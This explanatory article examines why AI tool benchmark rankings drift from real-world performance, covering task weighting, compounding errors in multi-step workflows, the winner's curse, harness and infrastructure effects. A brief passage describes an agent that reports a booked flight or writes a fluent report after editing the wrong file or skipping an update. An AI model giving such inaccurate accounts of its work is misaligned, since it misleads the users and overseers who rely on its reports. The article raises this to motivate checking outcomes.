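# Benchmark Scores and Observed Performance of AI Tools: Why Rankings Drift and How Execution Data Can Update Them

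## How AI tools are ranked and what observed performance means

An AI tool is any AI component that a person or program can call to do a step of work. Examples include language models, image generators, APIs (services that programs call over a network) and agents, which are language models that work in a loop, calling other tools and acting on what they return. Several tools can usually do the same step, and people commonly choose between them using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The scores rank the tools. A preset ranking is one that people settle before the tools have done any of the work in question.

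Observed performance is how good a tool's results are in the work people use it for. Much of that work consists of workflows, which are jobs with several dependent steps that may each need a different tool. A tool's place in a preset ranking may not match its results in a workflow, and the mismatch can change over time.

A shop owner might ask an agent for a picture of a red teapot to the left of two glass cups, and then for the same picture with snow in the background. The agent would have to generate an image and then edit it. *PerfGuard* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a tool library that includes four image generators (FLUX, SD3, PixArt-α and SDXL) and four editors (AnySD, UltraEdit, ICEdit and Step1X_Edit). A text description such as "produces images that match the prompt" fits all four generators equally well, so it doesn't help the agent choose. *PerfGuard* instead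 gives each generator separate scores for colour, shape, texture, two-dimensional position, depth, number of objects, and relations such as one figure holding another. Each editor has scores for seven kinds of edit, including removing an object and changing the background. All the starting scores come from two published benchmarks. For the shop owner's request, the agent needs a generator with high scores for colour, position and number, and an editor with a high score for changing backgrounds.

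Chen and colleagues also warn that such a table's preset boundaries of what each tool does well, which often come from benchmarks, "may deviate from actual task execution outcomes." We need to define some terms before asking how far they deviate and whether records of the tools' own runs can correct them.

### How a benchmark table comes about

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components of a predictive benchmark: a problem, a standard dataset, a metric and a public leaderboard. People make choices about each component, and a recent table for image tools shows how much these choices matter.

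Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MDMR-Bench*, tested eleven image models on 2,390 cases. Each case pairs an instruction with reference images, and the model has to combine them, for instance by giving the person in one photo the hairstyle from another. An LLM judge, meaning a language model that grades or ranks the outputs of other tools, did the marking. For every case the judge (Google's Gemini-3-Pro) wrote a checklist of yes/no questions, then looked at each model's picture and answered them. The questions fall under five headings:

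- whether the picture follows the instruction;
- whether it preserves the details of the references;
- whether the parts fit together plausibly;
- whether it leaves alone what nobody asked to change;
- whether it looks good.

The score under each heading is the share of "yes" answers. Zheng and colleagues took a weighted average of these scores, with weights of 20, 25, 25, 20 and 10 percent that they set by hand. They then averaged across five task families, weighting each equally, so a family with 101 cases counts as much as one with 982. Sorting the results gives the ranking.

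GPT-Image-2 came first with 88.8 points and Nano Banana Pro second with 85.1. GPT-Image-1.5 came sixth with 77.5. It has the second-highest score of the eleven models for following instructions, 90.3, but its score for leaving the rest of the image alone is 56.8, slightly below that of BAGEL, an open-source model with only 41.9 points overall. Dropping that second score from the average and rescaling the other weights would move GPT-Image-1.5 from sixth to fourth. But the shop owner wants snow behind the teapot and the teapot untouched, and for that step the dropped score may be the most important of the five.

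The judge, Gemini-3-Pro, also makes mistakes. When Zheng and colleagues had five people answer 5,924 of the checklist questions, it agreed with the majority about 85% of the time. Such errors have little effect on a ranking if they are spread evenly across the models, but more if they favour some of them.

Even with a perfect judge, a score estimates only a tool's expected result on further cases from the same source as the test data. Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for the score to approximate that result: the test data are independent of the models, the cases are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. A shop owner's requests come from a different source, so applying the score to them requires further assumptions.

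An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and limits on time and computing. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of 94 tasks from companies that use agents in their business, scores Claude Opus 4.6 at 64.41 out of 100 in the Claude Code harness and 53.45 in the Codex harness. A table that lists only model names would hide this difference. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

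### What a run leaves behind, and four measures of success

AI tools produce execution data as they are used. These records cover the task, the tool chosen, errors, cost, the output and any later judgement of the result. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for logging what software does, defines typical fields for such records. They include the kind of operation, the model requested, the type of output (text, image, speech or structured data), the number of tokens used (the units in which models process text) and, if the call failed, the type of error. Separate fields hold judgements of quality, including the name of the evaluation, a numerical score and a label such as "pass" or "fail". A person or grader has to assess the output to fill these in.

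Records of agents can be much more detailed. *Claw-Eval-Live* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office and computer-repair workflows, kept the trace of each agent's actions, the audit logs of the services it used, the state of those services afterwards and the files the agent left behind.

Even with such records, "success" can mean at least four things, and a run can succeed in one sense but fail in another.

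The easiest aspect of performance to measure is whether **the call returned without error**. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, distinguishes protocol errors, such as a request for an unknown tool, from execution errors, such as a failed API or an invalid input. Neither error occurs when an image generator draws three cups instead of the two requested. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe how Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, logs these failures by cause, including outages in its image-generation tool. Cursor brought every tool to at least 99% reliability, and often 99.9%. Heule and Katz also warn that error rates do not directly measure whether the agent did a good job.

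Checking whether **the output was correct** requires comparing it with the request. A grader can often check code by running tests, but for the teapot, a person or an LLM judge has to count the cups.

Another measure is whether **the user kept the result**. Cursor tracks what Heule and Katz call the "Keep Rate", the fraction of an agent's code changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. It also has a language model read the user's next message, since a user who moves on to the next feature is probably satisfied and one who pastes in an error report is not. For the shop owner, the equivalent would be publishing the picture rather than asking for another. Whether a result is kept is an imperfect measure of whether it is correct, since the owner may publish a picture with a flaw that nobody noticed or drop a faultless one after a change of mind.

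The last measure is whether **the whole job succeeded**. In Anthropic's example, an agent finishes by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome that matters is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Li and colleagues raise the same concern about office work, where an agent can write a fluent report after editing the wrong file or skipping a required update. They graded the work itself as far as the records allowed, and the best of the 13 models they tested passed 66.7% of 105 tasks.

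Workflows make this last standard harder to meet because errors accumulate. If the generator gets 90% of pictures right, the editor gets 80% of edits right, and the failures are independent, only 72% of the shop owner's jobs come out right. That is eight points below the editor's score, even though both tools matched their benchmark scores exactly. Part of the apparent gap between benchmarks and real use therefore comes from a change of measure, and a comparison has to use the same measure for both before attributing the gap to the benchmark.

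### Level gap and rank gap

A tool can perform worse in use than on a benchmark and still keep its rank. Rankings can also change when average performance does not fall. The table gives invented scores for three editors, measured as the percentage of correct edits, with two different outcomes in use.

| Editor | Benchmark | In use: all fall equally | In use: A and B swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 80 |
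| B | 80 | 60 | 90 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Average | 80 | 60 | 80 |

The level gap is the difference between a tool's benchmark score and its success rate in use. If all three editors have a level gap of 20 points, an agent that picks the one with the highest benchmark score still gets the best of them, because subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change their order. But the agent can still misjudge whether any editor is worth using. If repairing failed edits by hand takes so much work that an editor is worth using only when its success rate is above 75%, A and B look good enough from their benchmark scores, but none of the three reaches that rate in use.

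A rank gap is a difference between the order of tools on a benchmark and their order in use. If A and B swap scores, the average stays at 80, and anyone who checks only averages will find nothing wrong. But the agent picks A and gets 80% of its edits right, when it would have gotten 90% right with B. The rank gap therefore matters more for choosing between tools, while the level gap matters more for deciding whether to use a tool at all.

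Tool B overtakes tool A in observed performance only if A's level gap (its benchmark score minus its observed performance) exceeds B's by more than A's lead on the benchmark. For example, if A leads by 10 points and has a level gap of 10, while B has a level gap of minus 10 because it does better in use, the gaps differ by 20 points and B overtakes A. A small difference in level gaps can therefore reverse a lead of one or two points, but not a large lead.

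Real cases often combine changes in score with changes in rank. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of a medical case, reports results with one source of questions removed at a time. Individual scores moved by up to 13.5 points. The best and worst models kept their places and the order stayed broadly similar, although one model in between moved five ranks. This comparison changed only the test questions and involved no real patients, but it shows scores shifting more easily than ranks.

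*RehearsalBench* (2026) compares how 12 models rank on a benchmark about changes in companies with how they rank at forecasting the results of real changes. The rank correlation was 0.92, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones, and the same five models led both lists. One model still dropped from second place to fifth. The models in fourth to eighth place on the real changes had nearly equal scores, so small differences were enough to reorder them, and choosing one over another makes little difference to the user. Resampling the real changes gave an interval of 0.50 to 0.92 for the correlation, so the agreement may be weaker than 0.92 suggests.

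### Drift, and testing with and without users

Drift is a change over time in the relation between a preset score and observed performance. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured one source of drift in GenEval, a popular benchmark for image generators. GenEval grades pictures automatically, using an object detector and a model that matches images to text. Kamath and colleagues collected over 23,000 human judgements of pictures by eight generators. Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older model, scored 44.8 with the automatic grader and 42.5 with people. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a much newer one, scored 75.4 and 93.1. The automatic grader ranked Gemini third, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people ranked it first, less than a point ahead of Qwen-Image. Both sets of scores used the same prompts and pictures, so the error came from automatic grading methods that were out of date for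 the newer pictures.

The tasks can also go out of date. Li and colleagues note that a benchmark with a fixed mix of tasks can remain perfectly reproducible while the workflows people care about change.

Offline evaluation tests every tool on the same fixed set of tasks, away from users, and anyone can repeat the test. Online evaluation measures results while the tool serves real users. It may assign users to versions at random, as in an A/B test, so that differences in the results come from the version rather than from who chose it. Without random assignment, a tool that people save for their hardest jobs can look worse than it is.

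Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes two methods, an offline suite and controlled tests on live traffic. Cursor builds the suite from its own engineers' sessions and refreshes it every few months. The live tests catch cases in which the output looks correct to a grader but feels worse to the developer using it. They can also save money. In one such test, Heule and Katz tried a more expensive model for summarising an agent's context, found a negligible difference in quality and dropped the idea.

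Before a tool has done any work, a benchmark score may be the best information available. It can serve as a prior, an estimate of the tool's quality made before observing any of its runs. Suppose an editing tool scores 80 out of 100, and the developer of the agent that uses it treats that score as equivalent to 20 earlier runs, 16 of them successful. The tool then does 30 real edits and gets 12 right. Pooling the two gives 28 successes in 50, or 56%. If the developer had treated the score as equivalent to 200 runs, the estimate would still be about 75%, and the agent might keep using a tool that fails more often than it works. The right weight depends on how closely benchmark scores track results in use.

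## Theory: why an accurate benchmark can still give the wrong ranking

Suppose a benchmark has a perfect grader and no broken tests, and none of the tools saw its tasks in training. Each score is then an accurate record of what a tool did on those tasks. The ranking can still mislead someone who uses it to pick a tool, as simple arithmetic shows. Some of the causes produce only a level gap, while others also produce a rank gap.

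### The mix of tasks

Image generator A gets colours right in 90% of pictures and layout right in 50%. Generator B gets colours right in 80% and layout right in 70%. On a benchmark with as many colour tasks as layout tasks, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.75, so B ranks first. For a shop whose requests are 80% colour tasks, A would score 0.82 and B 0.78. The four success rates are accurate, but the benchmark's ranking is wrong for this shop. A does better than B once colour tasks make up more than two-thirds of the work, because A's lead on colour is half the size of B's lead on layout.

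*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) gives the general form. Each tool has a result for each criterion, and each user gives each criterion a weight. The tool's overall result for that user is the weighted sum of its results. Replacing the benchmark's weights with the user's usually changes this sum, so a different task mix nearly always creates a level gap. It creates a rank gap only if each tool is better on at least one criterion. If A beat B on both colour and layout, A would rank first under any weights.

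Anyone who publishes a single score has to choose how to weight the tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) shows three ways to weight tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a job AI agents can finish. An analyst can count every task equally, count every family of similar tasks equally, or use METR's compromise, which divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 100 tasks counts 25 times as much as a family of 4 under the first rule, the same under the second and 5 times as much under the third.

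Real rankings do flip this way. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) tests search methods for finding the right skill for an agent to use. Most of its 1,235 queries are of one kind. RRF comes first if that kind gets no weight, and BGE reranking comes first if it gets at least half the weight, even though the methods' answers are the same in both rankings.

Scoring rules can also set weights that few readers notice. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines a 498-task benchmark in which agents try to make code run faster. The benchmark combines the speedup ratios with a harmonic mean, which adds up one divided by each ratio. A task with a ratio of 0.00134 therefore adds about 746 to the sum, compared with 1 for a task with a ratio of 1. One such task carried 33.6% of the weight in Claude Opus 4.5's score. Punishing severe slowdowns is reasonable,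 but a user who could discard a slow result would want a different rule.

One remedy is to keep the scores separate and choose the weights for each job. The agent that Chen and colleagues built ranks tools by a weighted sum of their scores, with weights chosen to suit each subtask. This helps only if the agent picks sensible weights. Each score also covers its own mix of test cases, which may not match the user's. For example, a colour score might come mostly from pictures of one object, while the user's pictures each contain six.

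### Chains of steps

A benchmark may test one step at a time when the job needs ten. If the steps succeed or fail independently, a tool that gets 95% of steps right will get ten in a row right about 60% of the time. A tool that gets 90% right will do so about 35% of the time, so a five-point difference per step becomes a difference of about 25 points over the whole job.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider how many steps in a row a tool can complete. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of making no errors falls to *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. A tool that is 90% accurate per step therefore has a 50% chance of completing about 7 steps, compared with 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Two tools that score 99% and 99.9% on a single-step benchmark look almost tied, but the second can complete tasks about ten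 times as long.

Under these assumptions, chaining steps creates only a level gap and leaves the ranking unchanged, because the tool that is better at one step is also better at ten. Checks and retries complicate this. Suppose an agent checks each step and retries once if it finds an error. With a perfect check, the 90% tool fails a step only when both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time, so it completes about 90% of ten-step chains.

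Real checks miss some errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. The table applies those two rates to the ten-step chain, assuming the check never rejects correct work.

| Success per step | No check | Check finds 59% of errors | Check finds 91% | Check finds all |
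|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 80% | 93% | 98% |
| 90% | 35% | 62% | 83% | 90% |

If the 95% tool makes plausible errors and the 90% tool makes obvious ones, the first completes 80% of chains and the second completes 83%. The tool with the lower benchmark score now completes slightly more chains because its errors are easier to catch.

Errors at different steps are often not independent. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They then altered the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more errors the model made at turn 100. Larger models still showed this effect, but models that reason before answering were largely unaffected. Two tools with equal scores on single steps can therefore perform differently over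 a chain of steps, if earlier mistakes make one less accurate but not the other. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) proposes measuring this by scoring a model's tool calls once with a correct history and once with the model's own history. The difference shows how far errors spread.

Steps can also get harder because the job is longer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave the model Qwen3-8B simple arithmetic tasks of 24 and 48 steps, where the short task was the first half of the long one. The model got the 24 shared steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the difference seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A step's score from a short test may therefore not hold in a long job, even before any error has occurred.

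Recovery has the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues describe a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or lost for good. Suppose a tool makes an error in 3% of its clean steps, and each contaminated step has a 5% chance of ruining the run. If the tool never recovers from an error, about 11% of its runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each contaminated step, about 64% survive. With the same chance of recovery, a tool that makes errors in 5% of its clean steps would still complete 100 steps in about 49% of its runs. A benchmark of single steps would wrongly rank this tool below the one that makes fewer errors but never recovers.

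Recovery rates can be low in practice. *ReflectPO* (2026) used a language model to judge runs by Qwen3-8B on two multi-step benchmarks, and found that Qwen3-8B later fixed about 19% of its erroneous steps. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on the contradiction. Because these runs all failed, they can't show how often agents recover, but they suggest that many failing agents already had the information they needed.

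Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) show in *Beyond pass@1* that task length can change a ranking. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks of different lengths. On tasks that take a person under five minutes, Qwen3 30B succeeded 75.8% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 74.7%. On tasks of two hours or more, Qwen3 succeeded 34.3% of the time and Llama 54.5%. Each figure has a margin of about nine points, so only the long tasks show a clear difference between the two models. Length also mattered much more for some kinds of work than others. Average partial-credit scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

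Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents might fail at a constant rate per minute of human working time, which would give one law for extrapolating from short tasks to long ones. Later analyses, including one by Ord, found a failure rate that seems to fall as a task goes on. Zhao points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve. Suppose agents get through each stage of easy tasks 90% of the time and each stage of hard tasks 50% of the time, with equal numbers of both. Then 70% of runs survive the first stage, and 76% of those survive the second. The failure rate appears to drop from 30% to 24%, but only because more of the runs on hard tasks have already failed. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model", which seems about right.

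### Bottlenecks

If a workflow has two steps with success rates of 0.99 and 0.60, then 59.4% of jobs come out right. A perfect tool for the first step would raise this to 60%, while improving the second step from 0.60 to 0.70 would raise it to 69.3%. Even if a benchmark correctly identifies the best tool for the first step, using that tool adds at most 0.6 percentage points. If it costs much more, a cheaper tool with a slightly lower score is probably the better choice.

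In economics, Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production (1993) similarly holds that one weak step can waste good work on all the others. It is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) builds on this theory to argue that the gains from automation depend on how tasks are arranged in a workflow as well as how many of them AI can do.

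In the example above, the highest-scoring tool for the first step was still narrowly the best choice. That can change when the first tool's output affects how well the second tool works. Suppose generator A draws 99% of pictures correctly, but in a style that the editor edits correctly only 60% of the time. Generator B draws 95% correctly, and the editor edits 75% of its pictures correctly. The workflow then succeeds 59% of the time with A and 71% with B. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) excludes this case by assuming that a better model for one module never makes the other modules worse.

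There is good evidence against always relying on that assumption. Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026), in *Atlas*, studied workflows that find documents, sort them by relevance and write an answer from them. They predicted the accuracy of each combination of tools by multiplying the tools' separate scores, then compared the resulting ranking with the measured one. The rank correlation was 0.295 for the simplest workflow. It fell to 0.068 when they added a router, which sends questions to a larger or smaller model, and a loop that revises weak answers. The predicted top five included none of the measured top five in any of the three workflows.

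Gravara and colleagues got much better predictions by testing neighbouring steps in pairs to measure how the quality of one step's output affects the quality of the next. This raised the correlation to 0.947 for the simplest workflow and 0.882 for the fullest. The separate scores lacked information about how the tools work together, and the paired tests supplied most of it. Mixing tools can also introduce errors. Sharma, Fu and colleagues (2025) noticed this in *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* when they sent some steps from other companies' models through GPT-4o to enforce a strict format.

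The same problem affects anyone who judges a tool by the score of a whole workflow. *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two writing modules, which score 0.8 and 0.5 times the share of relevant papers they receive. The better module is in a pipeline that finds 20% of the papers, so it scores 0.16. The worse module receives 40% and scores 0.20. If each received half the papers, they would score 0.40 and 0.25. Adding more test tasks wouldn't correct the ranking, because the better module would still receive fewer papers each time.

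The workflow with the higher score is not always the better one to add to a workflow already in use. Suppose workflow A solves 70 of 100 jobs, B solves 65 of those same 70, and C solves only 40, including 20 that A misses. Someone who already runs A, and can recognise a correct answer, gains nothing from B and 20 jobs from C, although C ranks last. In practice, the choice between answers is sometimes wrong. *Designing Agentic AI Workflow Portfolios under Imperfect Selection and Compute Cost* (Abdolmaleki, Jasin and Wang, 2026) tested combinations of workflows with an imperfect selector on three datasets. The combinations beat the best single workflow on all three, but the gains varied widely (3.1, 7.5 and 0.9 points).

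### Picking the top score

Benchmarks have a limited number of tasks, so every score depends partly on luck. Suppose ten tools each have a true success rate of 80%, and each attempts its own random set of 100 tasks. Their scores will typically land about four points above or below 80, and the highest of the ten will be about 86 on average. Someone who picks that tool for its score will expect a success rate of about 86%, when its true rate is still 80%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Each tool's score is right on average, but picking the highest one favours tools that got lucky.

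This is a level gap at the top of the table, and it can also be a rank gap. If one of the ten tools has a true rate of 82% and the other nine have 80%, the best tool will come first only about a fifth of the time, because any of the others can score higher by luck. But picking one of the others lowers the true rate by only two points. Giving every tool the same tasks reduces the problem if the tools tend to pass and fail the same ones, because chance then affects their scores in similar ways.

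In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of the effect on public leaderboards. They drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on it, and recorded how far the winner's sample score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They repeated this thousands of times, averaged the results and adjusted the average for sample size. To check the method, they split each of 14 benchmarks in half, picked the leader on one half and scored it on the other. The leader's two scores differed by 2.4 points on average before the correction and by 0.7 after.

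On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, two systems tied for first place in February 2026 with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues put the inflation at 0.9 points, which is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the record score during 2025. They also found that the test could not reliably rank the systems within a leading group of 13, out of 173 entries. Inflation was greater on shorter tests, reaching 3.9 points on a 50-task test of following instructions.

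A user choosing among those 13 entries should probably go by price, speed, or a trial on their own work. Benchmark designers can reduce the inflation by adding tasks, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks. Separately, noise weakens the statistical link between benchmark gains and gains in use.

### Tuning to the test

The winner's curse would exist even if developers never looked at the leaderboard, but many work to climb it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. This can happen without cheating, because a developer who keeps whichever changes raise the score will keep some that help only with the benchmark's style of question.

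Suppose tool A would get 70% of a user's tasks right and tool B 75%. A's developer has tuned it to the benchmark's format, which adds 10 points to its benchmark score but none in use. A therefore scores 80% on the benchmark to B's 75%, even though B is better in use. If tuning had raised both scores equally, it would have opened only a level gap, with both scores too high but the ranking unchanged. Tuning opens a rank gap when some developers do more of it than others, or do it better. Adding tasks in the same format would shrink the winner's curse but would not remove A's advantage.

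A hidden set of tasks can reveal part of this. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) reports results from 20 teams whose planning systems were tested on public and private tasks. Private scores were 11.3 points lower on average, but the two rankings still correlated. The private tasks seem mostly to have lowered scores rather than changed the teams' order, though they may simply have been harder. The public scores took only eight different values across the 20 teams, so the public ranking could not separate many of them.

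### Whether the score measures the skill

A tuned tool can score high without much of the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. Measurement researchers call this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what its name suggests. If every prompt in a layout benchmark named the object on the left first, a generator that always put the first object on the left would get every task right. The grader would have made no mistakes, but the generator would still fail on "a cup to the right of a teapot". Poor construct validity can cause both kinds of gap. The ranking changes if some tools rely on the shortcut and others have the skill.

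Two tests of the same skill often rank models in different orders. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same stated concept often gave only weakly correlated rankings. *BenchBrowser* (2026) assembled alternative test sets for the same skill, and some of them reversed the order of models. A benchmark's label is therefore weak evidence about what its ranking will predict, although a user can't tell from the disagreement alone which test is wrong or whether the two tests cover different parts of a broad skill.

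Benchmark designers could do more to check validity before publishing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Only about half of the papers discussed validity, few used statistical tests, and nearly all had a weakness in at least one area.

External validity is whether a result holds outside the test conditions. A generator might handle layout well with two objects but fail with ten. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that a benchmark must "capture enough of the relevant structure of deployment settings" to predict performance there. A benchmark can fail to do this when deployment involves a different task mix, a longer chain of steps or different neighbouring tools. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests how well agents operate individual parts of web pages, and leaves to future work whether its scores predict success in whole workflows. Agreement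 between benchmarks can't establish external validity, since two tests with short, single-step tasks may agree closely and both be poor guides to performance on a long job.

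## Controlled checks: changing the setup, the tasks or the grader

Rerunning a test with the same model but one part changed shows how much that part matters. In 2026 several groups did this, changing the harness, the agent's machine or internet access, the tasks, or the grader. The size of each effect suggests how much of a benchmark lead could disappear when a tool is used in a different setting.

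### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. An agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has to discover the rules and the goal by making moves. A score of 100% means the agent finished every level at least as efficiently as a human baseline. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The table shows the score at four levels of reasoning effort, with the cost of the test to the nearest thousand dollars.

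| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With the Standard harness, moving from medium to max effort adds 24 points and nearly halves the cost, but effort barely affects the score with the adapter. Someone who tuned the effort setting in one harness would learn little about the best setting in the other.

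GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, showed a similar gap in November. It scored 100% with the adapter, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). With the Standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The two Astra models' scores differ by 7.6 points with the Standard harness, but both are at the ceiling with the adapter. The adapter's scores are therefore less useful for choosing between the models, even though they come closer to what each can do.

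OpenAI had already traced part of this effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the model's higher score to keeping its reasoning and condensing old messages. *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the model's output to about a sixth.

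In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against the moves so far, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. Some of the gain may come from selection, because Zeng and colleagues reran games that scored below 80, using a higher effort setting, and kept the better score. Even so, the same model has scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same games, so users need the score for the harness they will use.

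Harnesses can also change the ranking of models. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that suits a whole group. The tasks derive from more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. Most tasks start with a folder of files (a median of 188), some out of date or contradictory. An attempt passes only if it meets every requirement for correctness and safety.

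Koc and colleagues ran 18 of the models in all five harnesses. The best and worst of these models were typically 47.9 points apart within one harness, while the best and worst harnesses were typically 8.3 points apart for one model. The model therefore matters much more than the harness to someone choosing from the whole list, but most people would choose from near the top. Among the five highest-scoring models, the typical spread was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses. The table gives their pass rates as percentages.

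| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 55.4 | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 53.2 | 63.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.6 | 60.6 | 59.6 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 63.7 |

GPT-6 Astra comes first in Pi and Codex, Claude Fable 5.2 in Hermes and Claude Code, and GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenClaw. Several of these leads are under a point and could easily be luck, since each figure comes from 900 attempts at the same 100 tasks. But Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6 Astra by 7.6 points in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes, and loses to it by 4.7 points in Codex, which OpenAI makes. For a developer who has already chosen one of these harnesses, its column in the table is a better guide than the average.

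The effort setting reorders the models too. GPT-6.2 Astra rises from fifth at the lowest setting (50.5%) to first at the highest (66.4%), while Gemini 4 Carbon drops from second to sixth. Price may matter more than either change. GPT-6.1 Sol averages 61.4% at an estimated $0.19 per attempt, and GPT-6 Astra averages 62.5% at $1.10.

Several of ShellBench's authors maintain OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses, though it came third on average. A more serious concern is that GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the top three models, also judged 90 of the 100 tasks. It agreed with human reviewers on 89.9% of 278 sampled decisions, but that rate doesn't measure whether its errors favour particular models. Tasks have a median of 7.5 requirements, and wrongly marking one as unmet fails the whole attempt.

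Comparisons of whole harnesses can't identify which part makes the difference, because the instructions, tools and software all change together. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, separated two of the parts. They gave small models that run on a single home graphics card 15 tasks with transport data, five times each, under three conditions:

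- the model answered in one go;
- it answered in one go after reading a summary of how the input files were laid out;
- it worked in a folder where it could inspect the files, run code and revise its output.

Among the Qwen models with more than two billion parameters, working in the folder raised pass rates by 24 to 65 points over answering in one go. It helped more than the summary did on 11 of the 15 tasks, so most of the benefit seems to come from trying a solution and fixing it rather than from knowing what the files look like. A program could check the outputs of all the tasks, and García-Carrasco and colleagues expect this kind of feedback to help most where an agent can verify its own intermediate results.

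Sometimes a low score can look like the model's fault when the cause is a poor connection between the harness and the test. On the 350 software repair tasks in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, the model GLM 5.1 in the OpenClaw harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

### Machines and repeated runs

The scores of agents that write and run code also depend on the machine they work on. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, each with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic tried six resource settings while keeping the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same. The model scored six points higher with no resource limit than under the strictest setting, which stopped any run that went over the recommended amount, even for a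 moment.

Most of that gain came from the extra memory letting the agent succeed with methods that need more of it, such as installing large software packages, rather than from preventing crashes. Raising the limit to three times the recommendation cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by a further 1.6 points and raised the score by almost four.

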